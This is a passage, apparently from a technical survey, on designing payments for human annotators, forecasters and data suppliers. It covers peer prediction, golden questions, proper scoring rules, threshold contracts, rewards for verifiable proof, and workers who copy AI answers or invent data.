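| 0 of 3 | −0.06 | 0 |
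| 1 of 3 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.49 | −0.19 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.58 | −0.48 |

As soon as one worker copies, copying pays better than honest work, and the honest workers start to lose money. Workers can end up copying without conspiring, as long as each expects the others to use the same popular model.

If the model's error variance is below 8, even a lone copier is better off than if they had done the work. The copier's report may then be only half as precise as a careful one, but the saved effort of 0.25 outweighs the larger penalty. One such report does the buyer little harm, but if there are four, the buyer gets one machine answer for the price of four human ones.

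A bias that all the suppliers share has a similar effect. If every report is too high by 2, the gaps between reports and the payments stay the same, but the buyer's expected squared error rises from 1 to 5. The rule also penalizes a supplier who alone notices and corrects the bias, because their report moves away from the others. Their expected squared gap rises by 4, and their expected payment falls by 0.25.

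### Peer prediction for labels

Many buyers want categories rather than numbers, such as whether a comment is abusive. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules for this case, scores one person's report by comparing it with other people's.

Paying raters simply for agreeing with each other can encourage lying. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Raters have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A rater who has a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next rater had a good one. If pay depends on matching the next rater's report, this rater should claim to have had a good experience.

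Their remedy is to treat each report as a forecast of another rater's report. The buyer knows the probabilities, so it can use the first rater's report to calculate how likely each possible report from the second rater is. It then pays the first rater the logarithm of the probability calculated for the report the second rater actually gives. If the second rater is honest, the rater with the bad experience expects −0.69 from telling the truth and −0.76 from lying. The buyer can multiply these scores by one constant to make effort worthwhile and add a second constant to persuade raters to take part. For a measurement with normal errors and known variances, the logarithmic score is a fixed sum minus a multiple of the squared gap, the form that Cai and colleagues later used.

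But honesty is only one equilibrium. If every rater always reports a good experience, each gets −0.34 without trying the product, while honest raters average −0.63. The buyer must also know how experiences depend on quality.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the reward for this kind of blind agreement. Their rule covers yes-or-no labels, and each worker labels several items. For each item, a worker gets one point for agreeing with another randomly chosen worker, minus the rate at which the two would agree by chance, given how often each says yes on other items. If everyone always says yes, the score is zero because the point for agreeing is cancelled by a chance rate of 100%, and workers who label by tossing a coin also score zero on average.

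Suppose the correct answer is yes for half the items and careful workers are right 90% of the time. Two careful workers agree on 82% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, so each expects the difference, 0.32 per item. The buyer doesn't need to know how accurate the workers are. Careful work by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives the workers more. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) studies rules of the same kind, which reward agreement on a shared task and penalize agreement across two different tasks. These rules rely on workers not knowing which tasks they share.

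Non-negative pay is also easier to arrange for labels, because the score never falls below −1. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that adding 1 to the score is enough, but this raises the total pay. In the example, careful labelling earns 0.32 points per item, so a point must be worth at least 3.1 times the cost of labelling an item carefully. With the added point, a careful worker receives 1.32 points per item, or about 4.1 times that cost.

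Experiments with people have given mixed results. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites several studies of earlier peer-prediction rules in which participants reported truthfully, and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports.

### Learning over repeated rounds

A buyer who returns to the same workers can learn from earlier rounds what the one-off rule requires it to know in advance. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, build on Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. Their buyer knows neither how accurate the workers are nor what effort costs them. It tries different bonuses and watches how often two workers give matching labels. If each is right with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the buyer can solve for p:

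p = 1/2 + √(2 × match rate − 1) / 2.

A match rate of 82% implies an accuracy of 90%, so the buyer learns how much each bonus improves accuracy without checking any answers.

Workers who expect to return might shirk early on to push the bonus up. To prevent this, the buyer randomly divides them into two groups and ensures that what it learns from a group doesn't affect the bonus it offers that group. Over T rounds, the total loss from not knowing the best bonus grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so halving the average loss per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. The method also assumes that all workers are equally accurate at the same level of effort, so while it can correct a buyer's mistaken beliefs about the workers as a whole, it doesn't distinguish strong workers from weak ones.

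For numerical data, Liu and Chen, in *A Bandit Framework for Strategic Regression*, use future work as the reward. Each worker gets a flat fee slightly above the cost of the target effort. The buyer keeps a running score for each worker, based on the squared gaps between their past reports and estimates from everyone else's data. Only workers whose scores are close to the best get new tasks. Workers never owe the buyer money, and the extra fee can shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. This removes most of the cost of non-negative pay, provided workers expect many future jobs and want them.

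Under payment by comparison, exerting the target effort is no longer a dominant strategy. It is only an approximate equilibrium, so a worker could still gain a little by deviating. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone shirks, because a worker only needs to keep up with the others. Liu and Chen remove this second equilibrium by sometimes withholding a task at random from a selected worker, except when only one worker qualifies.

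Payment by comparison is expensive when workers differ in ability. The best worker must be compared with a rival, so the buyer must pay enough for the second-best worker to match the best one's accuracy. If their noise curves at effort e are 1/e and 4/e and the buyer wants a variance of 4, the stronger worker needs effort 0.25 and the weaker one needs 1. Both receive slightly more than 1, so the stronger worker earns a rent of about 0.75. The main analysis also assumes the noise curves are known, and the extension to an unknown curve covers only workers who share the same curve.

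Neither method detects joint copying. Workers who all submit the same model's labels match 100% of the time, and the formula for p then implies that they are never wrong.

### Why comparing several tasks does not stop copying

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives no reward for saying yes to everything, because such answers don't vary with the item. An AI model's answers do vary, so the rule can reward workers who copy them. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the items in the example, says yes to half of them, and makes mistakes independently of the human workers. Two workers who copy it agree on every item but would agree by chance on only half, so each scores 0.5. Careful workers each score 0.32 and also have to do the work.

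That 0.5 does not depend on the model's accuracy. Gao and colleagues point out that workers could coordinate just as well on something irrelevant, such as the length of an essay or a number computed from its title. They prove that the problem affects every rule that uses only the workers' reports and no advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. Suppose a signal that takes no effort to observe has the same statistical pattern across workers as the careful judgement the buyer wants. Any such rule then pays the same for both, so workers prefer the one that takes no effort.

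An informative source is more dangerous than an irrelevant one because even a worker acting alone may gain by copying it. Someone who goes by an essay's length while the others work carefully scores zero. Someone who copies the 80%-accurate model agrees with a careful colleague on 74% of items and scores 0.24, against 0.32 for doing the work. For the extra 0.08 to cover the cost of careful work, the buyer must pay 12.5 times that cost per point. A careful worker then receives four times the cost of the work, and joint copying becomes even more lucrative.

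*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) treats such low-effort signals as a separate problem and mentions a partial solution, measuring only the information that two reports share beyond what the low-effort signal contains. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to workers who use AI. The buyer first gets its own answers from a model, then groups the questions by the model's answer and compares workers only within each group. As before, workers gain when their answers to the same question agree and lose when their answers to different questions agree.

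Among the questions to which the model said yes, copiers always say yes. They agree as often across different questions as on the same question, so they score zero. Careful workers can still earn something, because they sometimes recognise the same mistake by the model. In the running example the scores are:

| Pair of workers | Rate of agreement | Ordinary score | Score within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
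| Both careful | 82% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| One careful, one copying | 74% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Both copying | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

These figures assume that the buyer has the exact answers that the copiers used. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, and workers may use a different model from the buyer's. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested how much correlation remains, using five models and two collections of human judgements. One had 3,459 social media comments that workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and the other had 10,461 comparisons between pairs of AI answers. Some correlation usually remained, even between separate answers from the same model, which rules out a guarantee against every kind of cheating. A worker who does the work and then blends their own answer with the model's may still score higher than an honest worker.

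A weaker guarantee covers workers who copy or guess on some or all questions. It requires careful workers' answers to share more information with each other, beyond what the buyer's AI answers contain, than copiers' answers share with theirs or with each other. This condition generally held when the buyer and the copiers used the same model but could fail when they used different ones, so the buyer has to guess which model its workers favour.

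Zhang and colleagues also replaced some of the human workers in the data with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, while others guessed or mostly gave the most common label. On the comparisons of AI answers, a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, against 70% with the ordinary multi-task score. On the three kinds of comment labels, the improvement was only one or two percentage points. These results show how well the score detects cheating, but not whether it changes workers' behaviour. The study also used only GPT-4 and weaker models. As models come to catch most of what careful people catch, there is less human information left for the score to reward.

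Peer prediction can also score AI models' answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model earns credit when its answer helps a second, possibly weaker model predict a third model's answer. This may help where no person can judge the answers. But if the models have learned the same mistake, one model's wrong answer predicts another's very well, as it does among workers who copy answers.

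### A few trusted checks

Joint copying works because the buyer compares workers only with each other. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if each task has even a tiny chance of including a trusted rater, careful work is essentially the only equilibrium of their rule. However, they assume that a worker who makes no effort can only guess. When workers can copy the 80%-accurate model, a worker whose colleagues all copy it scores 0.5 by copying and 0.24 by working, and a tiny chance of meeting a trusted rater doesn't close that gap.

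Gao and colleagues study how many checks are enough, and find that keeping peer comparison for the unchecked reports generally makes things worse. In their simpler scheme, the buyer pays for agreement with a trusted evaluator on a random share of the reports and a flat amount for the rest. A worker's pay then doesn't depend on the other workers, so careful work can be a dominant strategy. Adding peer comparison on the unchecked reports rewards workers for matching one another without doing careful work, and the checks have to outweigh that reward as well.

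The difference can be large. In the label example, suppose a trusted evaluator is always right and careful work costs one hundredth of a point. When compared with this evaluator, a careful worker scores 0.4 and a copier 0.3, so the buyer needs to check 10% of the reports if it pays a flat rate for the rest. If it instead uses the multi-task score for the rest, it must check about 68% before workers prefer everyone working carefully to everyone copying. This comparison counts only the checks and treats the rewards as free, as they are when teachers give marks or websites give points. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checking as very wasteful but omitted the formal argument. Wright and colleagues used the simpler kind of scheme in a large university class and reported that it worked well over three years.

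Trusted checks have the same effect on the four workers with numerical reports. Suppose the buyer pays everyone a fixed 1/2, compares a random tenth of the reports with the exact truth, and deducts 10/16 of the squared error on each checked report. A careful worker breaks even on average, and a worker who copies the AI model with error variance 9 loses 1/16 on average, no matter how many colleagues also copy it. A worker who corrects a shared bias now gains from doing so. But negative pay becomes a bigger problem, because a careful worker's average deduction on a checked report is 2.5, ten times their average pay.

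Checks do not stop workers from copying the answers of a better model. Under these payments, copying is still more profitable than careful work if the model's error variance, v, is less than 8. The buyer can, however, query the model directly. If the model's error is independent of the workers' errors and the buyer weights all the answers by their precision, the buyer's ideal cost falls from 2 to 2 − 1/v. Human effort remains worth buying until v falls to 1. When v is between 1 and 8, the buyer therefore still needs careful human work, but each worker would rather submit the model's answer, which the buyer already has.

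## Paying against known answers and verifiable evidence

Trusted checks work best when workers can't tell which answers the buyer will check, because they then have to treat every question as a possible test. Many buyers therefore hide questions with known answers, called golden questions, among the ones they want answered, and pay a bonus that depends on how workers answer the golden questions.

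### Grading several answers together

When pay can't be negative, a worker whose report is compared with colleagues' reports must be paid at least 2s²e² on average, where e is the worker's effort and s² is the variance of the gap between the worker's report and the colleagues' reports. If the buyer knows the true answer and compares the report with that instead, the gap is just the worker's error. If that error has variance 1/e, the bound becomes 2e, which is still twice the cost of the effort.

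Suppose the worker answers N questions with effort e on each, and the buyer secretly knows the answers to m of them. The same argument as for a single gap applies, but m test errors can provide up to m times as much information about effort as one, while raising effort on all N questions takes N times as much extra work as raising it on one. The worker's expected pay must therefore be at least 2eN/m in total, or 2e/m per question.

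This bound depends on the number of test questions, not on their share of the work. With two test questions, it equals the cost of the effort. With more, it falls below that cost, and only the participation condition limits how low the payment can go.

A single prize is then enough to reach the ideal cost, provided workers care only about average pay. The buyer pays the prize if the average squared error on the test questions is low enough, and nothing otherwise. For a target effort of 0.25 and normal errors, the contracts look like this:

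| Test questions | Lower bound on pay per question | Average squared error must be below | Chance that a careful worker wins | Prize per question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 3.6 | 54% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 76% | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 5.2 | 84% | 0.30 |

In every row, expected pay is 0.25 per question, exactly the cost of the effort. A worker who does nothing also breaks even, so the buyer should add a little to the prize. Any other level of effort loses the worker money on average.

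Grading in batches helps because a single answer is weak evidence of effort. A careful worker is sometimes far off and a careless one is sometimes lucky, but over 20 answers these accidents mostly cancel out. If the buyer tests only four answers out of 1,000, however, a careful worker still has a 46% chance of earning nothing for the whole job. Few people would accept that, so workers' attitudes to risk matter.

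### Threshold and linear bonuses

*How Humans Help LLMs* studies risk-averse annotators who are asked to pick the better of two model answers. An annotator considers each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise picks one at random. The annotator chooses η, and a higher η takes more effort.

The buyer can ask an expert to judge some of the same comparisons. The chance that the annotator and expert agree is (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how clear the comparisons are and how far the expert shares the population's taste. Suppose that in every comparison, 70% of people would prefer the first answer and the expert has a 70% chance of choosing it. Then c is 0.16, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone answering at random. On three of four public datasets, even an ideal test needed between 100 and 500 checked answers to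 become reasonably reliable. For an annotator who handles 1,000 comparisons a week, that is so much checking that the buyer might as well hire the expert to do the annotation.

*How Humans Help LLMs* instead proposes asking the annotator the same question twice. A careful annotator should nearly always repeat the first choice, even where tastes differ. In the paper's main simulations, careful annotators do so 99% of the time, so c is 0.98. At η = 0.9, one repeated question then gives as much statistical information about η as roughly 165 expert checks of the unclear kind above.

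However, this comparison assumes that careless annotators answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer, or always asks the same chatbot, is just as consistent as a careful reader. A bonus for consistency would reward both, so the buyer would still need another way to check how the annotator chooses.

The buyer can turn the test results into pay in two simple ways. A threshold bonus pays a fixed extra sum if the annotator passes at least k of n tests. A linear bonus pays in proportion to the share passed. The ideal for comparison is a buyer who sees η directly and can pay a fixed wage for it. With hidden effort, pay has to vary with the results, and a risk-averse annotator wants compensation for the variation. The buyer's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to

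1/√(I·n·log n) for a threshold bonus, and

1/(I·n) for a linear bonus,

where I = c²/(1 − c²η²) is the information in one test. No contract can improve on the order 1/(I·n). Going from 100 tests to 400 therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter with a linear bonus, but only to about 44% with a threshold.

The threshold does worse because, when n is large, an annotator well above the pass mark is almost certain to pass and gains by reducing effort. The annotator stops reducing effort at a margin of about √(log n / n) above the mark, where the chance of failing is still about 1/√(n log n). *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) had found that the loss from a threshold bonus falls exponentially with n, but workers in that model choose from a few separate levels of effort, so they can't reduce it slightly.

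If the annotator is risk-neutral, a linear bonus with the right slope eliminates the whole loss with any number of tests, even one, as long as the fixed part of the pay can be negative. Additional tests are useful because real annotators dislike risk and can't be charged money.

### Choosing the test questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, show that the threshold rate holds well beyond counts of passed tests, including for written answers whose quality scores are normally distributed around the annotator's level of effort. They also see a practical advantage in thresholds, because annotators given a pass mark know what standard to meet, while a linear bonus controls their choice less clearly.

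Liu and colleagues' theory implies that golden questions, which are used to test annotators, should have certain answers. Otherwise, a failed test may only reflect a different taste. The questions should also look like all the others, or annotators will save their effort for the tests. To find such questions, they use a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, and select the comparisons where its predictions are most confident. Among the most confident 10% of predictions, over 90% matched the recorded preference on most of the six datasets.

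They tried this on the survey platform Prolific with 90 annotators, who each judged which of two answers was safer in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the annotators, the golden questions looked ordinary. For the other half, they contained an explicit instruction to choose a particular response. Accuracy on the other seven comparisons was:

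| Type of golden question | Annotators who passed | Annotators who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of question seem to separate better annotators from worse ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking questions separate them better, but the evidence is weak. With only seven answers from each of 90 people, the four-point advantage has a standard error of more than five points. The experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder, because it had no group without a bonus.

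Golden questions selected by a model's confidence are ones that a model answers correctly, so an annotator can pass them by copying a good model. They are also easy for people, so passing them is weak evidence of care on difficult comparisons, where effort matters most. If there are only a few golden questions, annotators can also learn to recognise them and warn each other. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using a few tens of them, or up to a hundred.

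### Paying for forecasts

Sometimes the answer becomes known only after the worker reports, as when an expert estimates the probability that a project will succeed. A scoring rule sets the expert's pay based on the reported probability and the eventual outcome. The rule is proper if reporting their true belief always maximizes the expert's expected pay.

Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the quadratic rule as an example. It pays

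100 · [1 − (r − x)²],

where r is the reported probability of success and x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An analyst who believes success has probability 0.75 and says so will receive 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Any other report lowers the average by 100 times its squared distance from 0.75. Reporting 0.9 gives 79, and reporting 0.5 gives 75.

The rule makes lying unprofitable, but it may not make research worthwhile. Suppose the analyst's initial belief is 0.5, and research would move it to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability. Without the research, the analyst reports 0.5 and gets 75. With it, the analyst gets 81.25 on average. If the research costs more than the difference of 6.25, the analyst will skip it and honestly report 0.5.

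A cruder rule with the same maximum payment gives a stronger incentive. Suppose the buyer pays 100 if the forecast is on the correct side of 0.5 and nothing otherwise. An uninformed analyst is paid half the time and an informed one three quarters of the time, so the research raises the analyst's expected payment by 25, four times as much as under the previous rule.

Li and colleagues solved this problem for risk-neutral experts in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2022). As Liu and Saona describe the result, the rule that rewards information most, among those with payments between 0 and a fixed maximum, offers the expert a choice between two bets that are worth the same to someone who knows only the prior probability. If the prior chance of success is 20% and the maximum is 100, one bet pays 100 for success and the other pays 25 for failure. Both are worth 20 to an uninformed expert, and any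 useful information makes one of them better. The buyer needs to know only the prior to set the bets.

The disadvantage is that the expert has no strict incentive to report an exact probability. Every report above 20% earns the same pay, so an expert who believes 75% may as well report 60% or 90%. A buyer who needs an exact probability must accept a weaker incentive for the expert to do research.

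Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, ask for the cheapest payments that make the expert do research of known cost κ. Pay can't be negative, but there is no maximum. The answer is again a menu of bets, one for each possible outcome. The bet on outcome ω pays α/p₀(ω) if ω occurs and nothing otherwise, where p₀ is the prior and

α = κ / (E[max p(ω)/p₀(ω)] − 1).

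Here p is the expert's belief after the research, the maximum is over outcomes, and the expectation is over what the research might find. In the example above, the ratio is always 1.5, so α is 2κ. A correct bet pays 4κ, and the informed analyst expects to earn 3κ for research that costs κ. The remaining 2κ is rent, which the analyst could have earned by guessing.

For a given research cost κ, the buyer pays less when the research is more accurate. If the research always revealed which of the two outcomes would occur, the buyer would pay 2κ on average. With K possible outcomes, the buyer would pay κ·K/(K − 1) for fully revealing research. This payment falls as K grows because guessing becomes less profitable. With ten outcomes, the rent is a ninth of the cost.

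#### How much to learn, and when to report

In these models, the expert either does the research or doesn't. Osband's *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989), one of the earliest papers on the subject, instead lets the forecaster choose any level of precision, at a constant cost per unit. In the terms of the four-worker example, this is the noise curve 1/e.

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies a forecaster who predicts how a biased coin will land and can pay to flip it beforehand. After each flip, the forecaster decides whether to pay for another. The buyer of the forecast wants the scoring rule that leads to the most precise prediction.

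A simpler version, in which the forecaster fixes the number of flips in advance, shows how quickly the incentive to flip more weakens. Under the quadratic rule, if all biases are equally likely beforehand, n flips reduce the expected penalty for imprecision to 100/(6(n + 2)). If each flip costs 0.01, the forecaster makes 39 flips. To get 80, the buyer has to quadruple the payments.

Learning may also take place over a long period, as when an analyst searches a company's accounts for warning signs. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, ask whether the buyer should then ask for reports along the way, with rewards that change over time. One would expect this to help, because the rewards that best motivate an undecided analyst are wrong for one who is nearly sure. But a single report at the end gives equally strong incentives in three cases:

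- finding nothing leaves the analyst's belief unchanged;
- any discovery settles the question completely;
- discoveries can only ever point in one direction.

In the last two cases, reducing a later reward would also weaken the analyst's earlier incentive, because the analyst would expect to earn less in the future. Rewards that change over time can help only if beliefs drift while the analyst finds nothing, and if discoveries are inconclusive and can point either way.

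### Forecasters who dislike risk

Reporting 0.5 under the quadratic rule guarantees a payment of 75, while the honest report of 0.75 could pay only 43.75. With the exponential utility that Liu and Saona use, an analyst prefers the safe 75 if they would accept less than about 26 for certain instead of a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Less cautious analysts also move their reports towards 0.5, but not all the way.

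If the buyer knows how risk-averse the analyst is, it can correct for this. The analyst's utility from a payment s is −exp(−θs), where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. A payment rule is proper for this analyst exactly when the resulting utilities, used as payments, would form a proper rule for a risk-neutral analyst. So the buyer can take a rule that is proper for a risk-neutral analyst and set each payment so that this analyst's utility equals the payment under that rule.

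A buyer who doesn't know θ can learn much less. Liu and Saona prove that only very simple rules are proper at every level of risk aversion. Except when the analyst reports complete certainty, pay must either not depend on the report or take one of two values, a higher one if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a lower one otherwise. The two-value rule can reveal which outcome the analyst thinks is more likely, but not how much more likely.

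The best rule for motivating research is still a choice between two bets. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, the buyer should pay the maximum for a correct bet and nothing for a wrong one, so it doesn't need to know the analyst's risk aversion, θ. If instead success has a 20% prior chance and the analyst is moderately risk-averse (θ = log 2, with 100 as the unit of money), one bet should pay 100 for success and 68 for failure, and the other 0 for success and 100 for failure. These bets cost far more than the risk-neutral ones, which pay 100 and 25. But the objective is the strongest incentive within the payment limits, whatever it costs, and the same gain in expected utility is worth more money to a well-paid analyst.

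Moderate risk aversion can make research easier to motivate. In the example with equal odds, a risk-neutral analyst will pay up to 25 for the research and a moderately risk-averse one up to 26.3, because the research makes the bet safer as well as more profitable. As risk aversion increases further, the amount falls towards zero, because even an informed analyst might lose the bet and a very cautious one gives that possibility almost all the weight.

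### Paying for the accuracy of the trained model

Some buyers order a dataset, train a model on it (or have the supplier do so), and pay according to how the model performs on a small test set of their own, without looking at individual data points. In research on this scheme, effort is the number of examples the supplier collects. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that this research assumes every example is labelled correctly.

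Suppose a model trained on n examples answers a fraction 0.9 − 10/n of new questions correctly. Each example costs the supplier $1, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth $100 to the buyer. The best plan is to collect 316 examples, which gives an accuracy of 86.8%.

The buyer can get this by paying $100 per percentage point of test accuracy, minus a fixed $8,368. The supplier then gains or loses the full value of any change in accuracy, so it chooses to collect 316 examples and receives $316 on average. A single test question would be enough in theory, but the supplier would receive $1,632 if the model got it right and owe $8,368 if not. With 1,000 test questions, the standard deviation of the payment is about $107, and the supplier owes money only about 0.15% of the time.

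If the supplier can never owe money, a purely linear contract wastes money, because the buyer also pays for accuracy that took hardly any data to achieve. The buyer's best linear offer is then only about $7 per percentage point. The supplier collects about 84 examples, the model reaches 78% accuracy, and the buyer's net benefit is about $7,260 instead of the ideal $8,368.

The buyer could do better with a threshold, offering roughly $390 if the model gets at least 85.9% of the 1,000 test questions right. A supplier who collects 316 examples passes about 81% of the time. On average, that supplier breaks even, and one who collects any other positive number loses money. The buyer thus gets the ideal result without ever charging the supplier. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, the contract that gets the most accuracy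 from a fixed budget has this threshold form. When the supplier has only two possible levels of effort, finding that contract is the same problem as designing the most powerful statistical test of which level the supplier chose.

To set the threshold, the buyer must know how accuracy grows with data. If the best achievable accuracy in the example were 85% instead of 90%, a supplier who knew this would expect to lose money and would turn the job down. Under the linear contract, the same supplier would still collect 84 examples. Saig and colleagues suggest estimating the accuracy curve from small datasets, which is cheap but works only if the curve keeps its shape at larger sizes.

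*Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2024) shows that a simple linear contract secures at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible benefit when the buyer can only estimate the model's quality from a test set. The linear contract in the example achieves 87%. The paper also gives an efficient method for computing the optimal contract when the buyer doesn't know the best achievable accuracy.

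### Paying for proof

Expert work sometimes produces evidence that anyone can check, such as an input that makes a program fail. Zou studies a buyer who must choose between two actions, such as including a task in a benchmark or leaving it out. The right choice depends on whether the task is sound or flawed, and the buyer loses 1 if the choice is wrong. The expert privately believes that the task is sound with probability μ. The buyer considers all values of μ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

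The expert reports μ, then secretly chooses which kind of proof to look for and an effort level q between 0 and 1. Effort q costs kq²/2. A search for proof of soundness succeeds with probability μq, and a search for proof of a flaw succeeds with probability (1 − μ)q. The expert can hide proof but can't fake it, and pay can't be negative.

A buyer who could direct the search would have the expert look for proof of whichever state seemed less likely. Suppose μ is 0.8, so the buyer would include the task without further evidence. Finding proof of a flaw would change that decision. A search for proof of soundness could change it only by failing, and even a failed search makes a flaw more likely than soundness only if q is above 0.75.

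The expert has the opposite preference, because proof of the likelier state is easier to find. For a reward W, an expert looking for proof of soundness chooses q = μW/k, capped at 1. Expected pay is then kq², which is twice the cost of the effort, so half of it is rent.

#### Why the buyer pays only for proof

Paying an expert who finds no proof would only add to the buyer's costs. The expert's effort depends on how much more they earn by finding proof than by finding none, so the buyer would have to raise the reward for proof by the same amount to keep effort unchanged.

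Pay should not depend on the expert's initial report either, though this is less obvious. The buyer would like to reward experts who think the task is sound for finding flaws, and experts who think it is flawed for proving it sound. But an expert who was nearly sure the task was sound would then claim to think it flawed, look for proof of soundness and probably collect the reward. To keep reports honest, among experts looking for the same proof, those who think it more likely to exist must be offered at least as large a reward. The buyer wants to do the reverse and save the larger rewards for proof that is unlikely and would change the decision. Because of this conflict, the buyer does best by offering the same reward to everyone who looks for the same proof. Experts then have no reason to lie about μ, and the buyer can use their reports to interpret a failed search.

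#### From two rewards to one

The buyer should reward proof of either state equally when search costs are low (k up to about 0.10). Each expert looks for proof of the state they already believe in, but a modest reward makes them search so thoroughly that failure is informative. At full effort, finding no proof of one state proves the other, so it doesn't matter which one the expert looks for.

Above 0.10, the buyer should reward only one kind of proof, even though both mistakes are equally costly and neither state is more likely on average. Say it rewards only proof of soundness. Experts who believe the task is flawed now have to look for evidence against their own view. They succeed less often, but when they do, the buyer's decision changes. At the switch, the figures are:

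| | Both kinds rewarded | One kind rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for proof | 0.161 | 0.185 |
| Chance that the buyer pays | 73% | 45% |
| Expected payment | 0.118 | 0.083 |

The buyer makes more wrong decisions with one reward, but at this search cost the saving in pay exactly offsets the loss from those decisions. At higher search costs, the saving is larger than the loss.

At a second switch, when k reaches about 0.28, the best reward drops abruptly from about 0.35 to about 0.08. With the larger reward, the buyer always concludes from a failed search that the task is flawed, whatever the expert believed at first. With the smaller one, experts search less hard, and a failure no longer overturns a strong belief that the task is sound. At k = 0.4, for example, the buyer will include the task regardless of the search result if μ is above roughly 0.525. Experts with μ above that level are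 the most likely to find proof and collect the reward, but their searches never affect the decision. The buyer can't exclude them, because they would report a lower μ, so it keeps the reward small to limit what it pays them.

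## Paying for more samples when suppliers can invent data

In the four-worker example, working harder can mean taking more readings. Suppose each reading has variance 100 and costs 0.01. A worker who takes 25 readings spends 0.25, and their average has variance 4, which matches the noise curve 1/e. The buyer wants 25 readings from each of the four workers. But each worker now hands in a list of numbers, and the buyer can't tell which ones were measured and which were invented, copied or altered.

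### Counting points and comparing averages

If the buyer pays 0.012 per reading, an honest worker earns a profit of 0.002 on each one. A worker who types in random numbers earns the full 0.012 and can submit as many as they like.

The buyer could add a check and pay a worker only if the worker's average is close to the average of the others' data. If everyone takes 25 honest readings, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of 2.31. If the buyer rejects any gap above 4.62, an honest worker passes 95% of the time and expects a profit of 0.036. Another worker takes five readings and invents 20 more with the same average and a realistic spread. This worker passes only 68% of the time, but spends 0.05 on readings and expects a profit of 0.155.

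The peer-comparison payment doesn't have this fault, because it pays nothing for the number of points as such. At the penalty rate of 1/16, a worker with n real readings expects a penalty of 6.25/n for their own noise, however many invented points they add around the same average. One more real reading reduces this penalty by 6.25/(n(n + 1)), and the worker keeps collecting until that gain falls below the cost of a reading:

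| Real readings so far | Expected gain from one more | Cost of one more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.208 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.0149 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 0.0104 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.0096 | 0.01 |

The worker stops after the 25th reading. A worker who stops at five and makes up the other 20 expects to lose 0.80, the same as any worker who puts in effort of 0.05.

Comparing averages still has two weaknesses. First, a buyer who wants to train a model needs more than the average, and 25 copies of a single number can have the right average. Second, suppliers with prior beliefs about the data can gain by inventing some of it. Suppose the data are tosses of a bent coin, and everyone's prior belief about the coin is equivalent to having already seen two heads and two tails. A worker who tosses it ten times and gets eight heads should estimate the chance of heads at 10/14, or 71%, rather than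 80%. The best estimate earns the highest payment on average, so the worker gains by adding two invented heads and two invented tails, which brings the share of heads in the submitted data to 71%.

### Sensors that misreport readings and quality

One solution is to ask each source for its raw measurement and its best estimate separately. In *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources*, Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues (2019) study sensors that choose their own accuracy and can lie about both numbers. Together, the two reports imply how accurate the sensor claims its measurement is. If the prior mean is zero and a sensor reports a measurement of 6 and an estimate of 3, it is claiming that its measurement deserves as much weight as the prior. If the buyer paid more for higher claimed accuracy, every sensor would soon claim to be perfectly accurate.

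Chen and colleagues instead base each sensor's pay on a comparison between its best estimate and another sensor's raw measurement, with penalty rate β. With the noise curve 1/e, a target effort of 0.25 and a prior variance of 4, β is 1/4. As the prior becomes vaguer, β falls to 1/16, the rate in the four-worker example. If costs rise at least in proportion to precision, it is an equilibrium for sensors to exert the target effort and report honestly, and their expected pay equals the cost of that effort. The same rule works when a sensor takes several measurements at a fixed cost each. The buyer must then find the cheapest combination of measurements that reaches the required accuracy, which is a version of the knapsack problem.

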